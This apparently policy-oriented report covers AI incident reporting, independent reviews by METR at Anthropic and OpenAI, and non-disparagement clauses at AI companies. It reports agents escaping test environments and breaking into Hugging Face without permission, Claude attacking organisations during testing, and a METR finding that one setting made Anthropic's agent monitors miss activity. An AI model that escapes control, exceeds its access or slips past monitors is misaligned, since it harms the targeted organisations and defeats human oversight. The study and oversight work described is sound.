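Many rules are worded so loosely that the company can decide what they mean. In the White House commitments, companies agreed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean giving those teams a veto over launches or a larger budget. Wang and colleagues had two people apply the same questions to the same companies, and the two disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies had published. A company will rarely have to admit breaking a promise if trained researchers cannot agree on whether it did.

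Companies have a reasonable case for some discretion. They cannot foresee every result, and a rule tied to a fixed test score may stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. But they could still explain afterwards how they used that discretion, which would give outsiders something to check.

A company can also revise a voluntary rule before it has to follow it. Anthropic did so when it dropped its firm promise on safeguards in February 2026, and OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. Both companies gave reasons, and a rule written in 2023 may be a bad fit for the models of 2026. But a company that changes a rule in time never breaks it, so outsiders who look only for broken promises cannot tell whether the company behaved well or lowered its standards.

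The last problem is that no general rule makes AI companies publish near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are often the best warning of a worse failure. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach includes one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before a security tool raised the alarm on June 27. If the break-in had never happened, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to tell anyone about those earlier signs.

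OpenAI's new reporting framework could reveal more near misses. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. This process matters because a company cannot disclose incidents that its employees never report to it.

### What incident reporting has made public

Incident-reporting laws could make the public less dependent on companies' goodwill, but so far they have produced very little that the public can read.

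#### California

California does not appear to have published any figures yet on incident reports under SB 53. Under the statute, the state's Office of Emergency Services is to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

The law aims to produce evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer and colleagues write that the way officials sort incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also warn that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

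*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement from November 18, recommends wider incident reporting and refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments. That figure is not a count of reports under SB 53, and if Johnston is right about the law's limits, companies may not have had to report many of these incidents. Any change may be slow, because California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass unless legislators or the governor use a faster route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

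Regulators can also demand evidence directly. Nolan reports that around the start of October, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena can cover internal records that no company would publish, but the public may not see the results unless the authorities bring a case or release their findings.

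#### The European Union

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds specific deadlines.

In the wiki case, the Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. But it would not say when the report had arrived, according to Nolan. The public therefore does not know whether OpenAI sent it in June, in August or after the Reuters story. The date would show whether OpenAI told officials promptly while withholding news of the incident from the public.

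OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after a library of software for programmers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming this, and adds that the EU's AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The missing report is not necessarily a breach because, according to Euractiv, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

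Some headlines made enforcement sound further advanced than it was. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the wiki case. In early December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. The requests, sent in October, concerned OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

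The Act may not cover these events, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute that reading. If the lawyers are right, a company might have to report an accident with a finished product but not the same accident during earlier testing.

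## What can outside reviewers check, and what may they publish?

Outside reviewers can check whatever a company agrees to show them. In 2026 their access ranged from six days with selected records at OpenAI to eleven weeks with internal research data at Anthropic. Reviewers can usually publish their conclusions, but the company normally decides how much of the supporting evidence becomes public.

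Most reviews go less deep than these two. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have typically tested models through an online interface, without seeing the systems in which a company builds and uses them.

### The terms of a review

The invented company from earlier launched a model on March 6 even though one of its cyberattack tests had crashed. Suppose it now lets in an outside reviewer.

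If the company asks whether the model is dangerous, the reviewer will test the model and may never hear about the crash. If it asks whether staff followed the safety framework, the reviewer will need the test report of March 3. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call the second kind of review a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company with lax rules could easily pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

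Access and time limit what a reviewer can find. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the same models over the internet would have had little chance of finding it.

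A reviewer paid by a company has a reason to please that company, and free access can have a similar effect. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use.

The company may also have the right to redact the reviewer's report. It might remove the crashed test because it points attackers to a weakness nobody has examined, or because it is embarrassing, and readers could not tell which. So it matters whether the reviewer may at least say that something important is missing. "The company's testing was broadly adequate" is much less reassuring if the next sentence is "The company removed a finding that counts against this conclusion". The second sentence reveals no technical secret, so a company has little security reason to forbid it.

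### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the results of its longest investigation inside an AI company so far. The report addresses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

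A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse the data.

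METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for work where success is harder to define.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less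 closely to the tests than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause, so the exact share matters less than whether the pace has doubled.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that they showed one sudden jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

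#### What Anthropic removed

The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

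Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included the computing power used in each area of training, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. The stated aim is plausible, because a competitor could learn from such figures which methods were working. But the figures are also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how far Anthropic was protecting the world rather than its business.

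Readers can therefore check METR's conclusion only in part, because they can assess AECI but not most of the evidence that influenced METR more. Publishing everything would have let other experts try to weigh that evidence, though it might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but also backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full report without Anthropic having to share it with competitors.

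#### What the August risk report left out

The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

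Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But Anthropic's threshold also uses the number two, and the public could not know how close to that threshold the company thought it was. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

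Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that earlier in the week of METR's report, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Her conclusion shows that even a heavily redacted review can give outsiders enough information to challenge a company's position. The timing of Anthropic's announcement does not prove that METR changed the company's mind, since Anthropic was already considering the question.

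METR had also criticised Anthropic publicly in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own later tests of the model. It published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

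Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence. However, METR (2026) stated in the updated version that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer's frank assessment of a report's reasoning may therefore not cover the company's decisions about what to publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI set a narrower task after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, asking METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments. noze's *The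 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that they took no payment from OpenAI.

The investigators analysed transcripts of the agents' activity. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had limitations. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

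Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also chose the period, asking the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, when many of the key events took place. That left out the earlier warning signs that Axios reported. The reviewers could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI had not stopped them sooner.

Some readers of the report found these limits surprising and doubted that the method would work in a more serious case. METR has also called for much broader access than it had at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

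OpenAI responded partly by publishing its own 37-page account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, August 26. The report covers events before and after that week and describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. This may help explain the restrictions, since a company has more to lose by exposing an unreleased model. OpenAI also said that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Their involvement makes the account more credible, but for most of the period the public still depends on what OpenAI chose to report.

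OpenAI's redactions were much lighter than Anthropic's. The investigators said that, apart from what they noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring, but it covers only information they had seen. A company can avoid redacting a damaging record by never showing it to the reviewer. Anthropic gave METR broad access and then withheld much of the evidence from the public. OpenAI withheld less of what its reviewers found but gave them narrower access, so comparing redactions alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was more open.

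OpenAI has since given METR more time. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Both of these investigations took place at a single company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission and beyond the company's control. It considered whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed.

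The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's posts as reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

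An advantage of this arrangement is that a company stands out if it refuses to take part when its competitors have agreed. But the assessment covered only February 16 to March 16. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a prototype that METR may never have seen.

### Anthropic's offer of continuing access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment.

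Anthropic had started giving METR this access by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

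The promise goes further than METR's November assessment, which measured the speed of research rather than Anthropic's compliance with its own rules. A reviewer who stays for months could watch staff handle a failed test instead of reading about it afterwards.

Gyges (2026) criticises the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

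METR publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports within six months, which weakens the charge that it is too friendly to the company. It is also less short of money since announcing about $71 million in funding commitments in August. The criticism that it lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation and doesn't have the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

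### Three designs for outside review

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such reviews more regular. The three main designs overlap, but they start from different questions.

| Design | Main question | What the reviewer sees | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review, as proposed by Homewood and colleagues | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | At a minimum, documents such as organisation charts; at most, internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code | Anything from a statement that a review took place to a summary report |
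| Audit | Are the company's claims true, and does it meet the relevant law or standard? | Confidential information, under secure conditions | Whatever the law or the contract provides for |
| Embedded assessment, as proposed by Charnock and colleagues | Does the company manage the risks of the AI it uses internally? | Systems, staff and documents, with access similar to that of employees who do comparable work | A detailed report at least every three months |

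A compliance review is the most modest of these. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues propose, a large accounting firm would check structural documents directly against the framework, and the company would announce only that the review had happened. In the most thorough version, AI experts would join the accountants every year, and the company would delay some of its plans until it complied in key areas.

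Audits are more formal and typically provide more assurance. In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information to verify AI companies' claims. Charnock and colleagues cite the argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and others, that AI companies could learn from industries that already have on-site reviews. They also cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law's requirements.

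Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously. Reviewers would get any information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. The company could redact sensitive details, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the reviewers would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. METR already disclosed this in its November assessment, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

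#### Dependence on continued access

Under a voluntary compliance review, the company can choose the reviewer, pay the fee and decline to have another review, so a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. A large accounting firm may be able to do without one AI company as a client, but it knows less about AI than a specialist evaluator. The specialist has only a few leading AI companies to examine. Combining the two, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, would help with expertise and might make it harder for the company to pressure either.

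A legally required audit deals with this problem better, because a company that falls out with its auditor must find another one and cannot end the scrutiny. But if the company may choose the replacement, auditors still have a reason to build a reputation for being easy to work with. Charnock and colleagues also note that few organisations are qualified to do this work, which could leave a company with little choice or push it towards a weak auditor.

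Embedded reviewers have the most to lose, because they need access every day. Charnock and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the terms in advance, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the most serious concerns would go to a government agency if other measures had failed. These steps would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding. However, their list of ways to reassure companies includes an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before publication, which would undo much of this protection.

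They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. This would protect the company's secrets but not stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of a job at the company they are reviewing. Charnock and colleagues cite a US rule that covers that case by barring some senior bank examiners, for a year, from paid work for a bank they have supervised.

#### Employees who hold back

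Reviewers also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the obstacles to a compliance review. For example, an engineer who knows that a test was skipped may say nothing for fear that the reviewer's notes will reach a manager. But Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence from other fields that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management.

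How freely staff speak to a reviewer probably depends a lot on the setting. In a short compliance review or audit, they may meet the reviewer only once, in an interview the company arranged. Homewood and colleagues recommend appointing an employee to coordinate the review, which saves time but could also let the company know who spoke to whom. A law that requires an audit does not remove the fear of speaking openly unless it also protects the people who answer the auditor's questions.

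Embedded reviewers have more chances to earn employees' trust, because they can talk to them informally over weeks or months. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to disclose more in such conversations, including concerns they have not raised with management, but mention this as a risk to the company's intellectual property. Some of their safeguards, such as supervising evaluators, logging their activity and escorting them around the building, could make employees more cautious about speaking to the evaluators.

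Rules on publication can have the same effect. OpenAI requires Apollo Research to confirm or independently establish what employees tell it, which protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings. But asking the company to confirm a claim that only three people could have made may reveal the source. A reviewer with broad access could treat the conversation as a lead and ask for a whole set of test records, so that the request wouldn't point to the person who talked.

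## What have AI companies barred former employees from saying?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used non-disparagement clauses that barred some former employees from criticising them, even on the basis of public information. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2024 that they were dropping these clauses from their standard agreements. Google has removed its clause from new contracts, but some of DeepMind's UK staff still had it in theirs in early November 2026. None of these changes lifted the separate duty to keep confidential information secret.

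### OpenAI's exit agreement

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. Piper thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

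The agreement barred disparaging statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke it was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered, with no stated limit. Another term banned interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and staff. Some critics thought this could cover almost anything that hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, read it more narrowly, as a ban on stealing those relationships. Because the terms were secret, people who had signed could not openly compare interpretations.

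The agreement came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign it and told the news site Vox about the terms. Others then spoke up, including Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI for almost five years, who had not signed either. She called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the clauses. The Decoder points out that he had signed contracts that allowed the practice, though he may have signed without noticing the relevant passage.

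#### Why the equity made it effective

Much of the pressure to sign the agreement came from its timing. Employees accepted equity as a large part of their pay and earned it over several years, but OpenAI presented the exit agreement only when they left. Companies normally offer departing employees something new in exchange for silence, such as severance pay, and those who decline keep what they have already earned. Employees who declined OpenAI's agreement could lose equity they had already earned.

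Signing had no immediate downside, especially for someone with no complaints. Hilton left OpenAI on good terms and had no plans to criticise it. He later wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

Even after signing, former OpenAI employees had something to lose by speaking until they sold their equity, and they could not sell whenever they liked because OpenAI was a private company. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, said that she could sell only at intervals and that OpenAI had not allowed her to give her equity away.

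Even a small risk of losing vested equity could be a strong deterrent. Suppose a former employee has equity worth $2 million and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would take it back over a critical blog post. The expected loss from publishing the post is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000. The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

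The secrecy also helped OpenAI, because outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction, and people considering a job there could not find out about the terms in time to negotiate. Not everyone was threatened with losing equity. One person who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit, had no equity and signed an agreement without that threat.

#### What the release covered

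After Piper's report, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI sent the releases by email, and their wording varied.

| Former employees | What OpenAI did | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
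| Most who signed after 2019 | Emailed to release them from the ban on criticism and the ban on poaching staff or customers | The rest of the agreement |
| Those who signed earlier | Did not always email them, but released those who asked; told at least one that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement | In that person's case, the whole agreement, though OpenAI would not use it |
| Those with mutual clauses | Did not release them | The whole agreement |

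The emails left some recipients unsure whether they were free to speak. Barnes noted that her original agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Another former employee wanted to announce the release but realised that the agreement still barred mentioning that it existed. OpenAI gave permission when asked, but a more cautious person might never have asked.

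Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a mutual non-disparagement clause, and she thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably had one too. If she was right, Anthropic's leaders may have had a contractual duty not to criticise a direct competitor.

#### Working out who could speak

Few former employees said publicly that OpenAI had released them from any promise not to criticise it, so a group of outsiders listed former staff and invited them to say whether they were free to speak. The group counted more than 500 people who might have signed such a promise, and only five had reported being released. An early version of the list included at least 12 people working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations. The group argued that the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate or regulate OpenAI while a secret contract barred that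 person from criticising it.

The idea came from "warrant canaries". The law may bar a company from mentioning a secret government demand for customer data. But before any demand arrives, the company can post a statement that it has never received one. If it later takes the statement down, customers can infer that it has. Similarly, if nearly everyone who had left OpenAI declared that they were free to speak, people could reasonably suspect that the few who said nothing were not.

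This works only if most of the people who are free to criticize say so. Suppose 20 of 100 former employees are still barred from criticism. If 60 of the other 80 say they are free, 40 people remain silent, and half of them are barred. If only four say so, 96 remain silent, and about 21% of them are barred. That is barely more than the 20% in the whole group, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from a person's silence.

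The actual response was closer to the second case. According to Piper, the overwhelming majority of people who received a release email made no immediate public comment. But she was confident that OpenAI had released most of them, because about half a dozen former employees she already knew, and many others, had told her so. The compilers also removed some people who had never signed at all, including Geoffrey Irving, then research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Chris Painter, METR's head of policy. The list cleared people who replied, but it did not reliably show whether the rest were still bound by an agreement.

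One objection to the list was that officials and evaluators often have good reasons to avoid attacking a particular company, whatever they have signed. This probably explains some of the silence. But a contractual ban, unlike a choice to stay neutral, would put an evaluator at risk of a penalty for speaking out if something went badly wrong. The public also can't allow for a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. Barnes had recognised a related problem before the agreement became public and sold her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict with METR's work.

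### Anthropic's severance agreements

One of Anthropic's co-founders wrote in a 2024 online comment that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US. The co-founder said that Anthropic had never tied these clauses to vested equity, but that using them routinely conflicted with its mission. The company had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1 of that year, according to the co-founder.

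Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not threaten to take away equity. This difference is important because someone who turns down a severance agreement loses the severance pay but keeps what they have earned. The pay can still be hard to refuse for someone who has just lost their job. The co-founder did not explain what Anthropic could have claimed from someone who took the money and then criticised the company.

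Anthropic also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so. A follow-up comment clarified that the company was not denying that some had been confidential. Anthropic promised not to enforce the clause against people who had already signed if they wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. This is narrower than a full release, because a former employee who objected to Anthropic's commercial deals or its treatment of staff could not be sure that the promise applied. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would keep to mutual agreements.

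### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

Some UK staff at Google DeepMind agreed to the ban when they took the job, because it was in their employment contracts. The Washington Post reported this on November 3, 2026, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees. Both employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) explains that the ban continued after a person left and had no end date. Google has not disclosed how many people have the clause in their contracts.

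Press accounts of the contract do not mention any threat to equity. The main danger for a critic was that Google might sue.

#### Sofia Liguori

The clause became public because Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, defied it. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's military work, in particular Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel, and an April 2026 agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google has said its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

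Liguori first raised her concerns inside the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the project in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language". She and more than 600 colleagues also unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal.

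A Google DeepMind engineer resigned on October 20, 2026, in protest of a Pentagon contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she urged colleagues in a letter to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall. She then told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google and that she had decided to ignore it. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different".

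The non-disparagement clause barred Liguori from criticising the contracts she objected to. A confidentiality agreement alone would have left her free to do so, because she worked on power grids and the contracts were already in the news.

#### What Google changed

After Liguori spoke out, other UK employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the ban to George Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving.

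Google also said it had recently changed its contracts for new hires. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment. Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and a spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

Neither change helps people who still work at DeepMind to criticise Google in public. The executive's assurance covered only people who leave, and the new contracts dropped only the ban on criticism after employment. The researchers with the most recent knowledge of Google's AI may therefore have to resign before they can speak freely. Many employers expect current staff not to attack them in public, and a company can reasonably want to hear a complaint before it becomes public.

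Staff want Google to amend the old contracts too. Google had not done so by November 5, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Liguori told Ette Media in *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that speaking out had been worth the legal risk, and encouraged others to speak out.

### Meta and xAI

Outsiders know much less about the terms at Meta and xAI. Neither company's agreements with departing AI researchers appear to be public.

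Meta has, however, enforced a non-disparagement clause against a former employee in another field. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book while the case continued because she had accepted such a clause in her severance agreement, though the book stayed on sale.

### Why an unenforced clause can still silence people

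Google's assurance probably does reduce the risk to its critics. Suing a former researcher over a safety warning would look terrible, especially after promising not to. But an assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract term. New executives might not want to honor it, or Google might decide that a particular critic had gone too far. Spider's Web also distinguishes between saying a clause won't be used and removing it from the contract.

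A court might not enforce a lifetime ban, but a former employee could spend years and a great deal of money on the lawsuit even if they won. Google can afford such a lawsuit much more easily than an engineer can. One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

Another possible explanation is that Google used standard wording without much thought, and changing old contracts takes more work than changing the template for new ones. Google may also want protection against a former employee who runs a dishonest campaign, although defamation law already covers many false statements. Spider's Web adds that employees who criticise their company may not be impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack the full context. These are reasons to examine critics' claims, but they don't explain why a company that has promised not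 to use a clause needs to keep it.

Some people keep quiet simply because they agreed to. Barnes said she could not recall the financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. But she thought signing had probably influenced them somewhat, because she wanted AI companies to see that she kept her agreements and could be trusted with confidential information. If others feel the same, the clause most affects careful people who take promises seriously, who may be the critics most worth hearing.

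It is hard to tell how much criticism such clauses have prevented, because nobody can count the articles that former employees decided not to write. The evidence from DeepMind is mainly two anonymous interviews, an internal discussion and the account of Liguori, who spoke out despite the clause.

### What confidentiality agreements still forbid

Once a non-disparagement clause is removed, former employees can express an opinion of the company, but confidentiality agreements often still prevent them from explaining it. Barnes wrote in 2024 that these agreements were one of the biggest obstacles to criticism of AI companies, because they cover anything a person observed inside the company.

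At the invented company, a former tester could call the testing careless but could not mention the crashed cyberattack test, unless the law protected that disclosure. The company could reply that it tests every model thoroughly, and readers would have to judge between the two claims without seeing evidence for either. Similarly, a DeepMind engineer who had seen unpublished terms of a military contract could condemn what newspapers had printed about it but could not correct any errors in those reports.

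Barnes also described pressures that do not depend on any contract, so OpenAI's release emails could not remove them. A company might become less willing to work with a critic on research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Some researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

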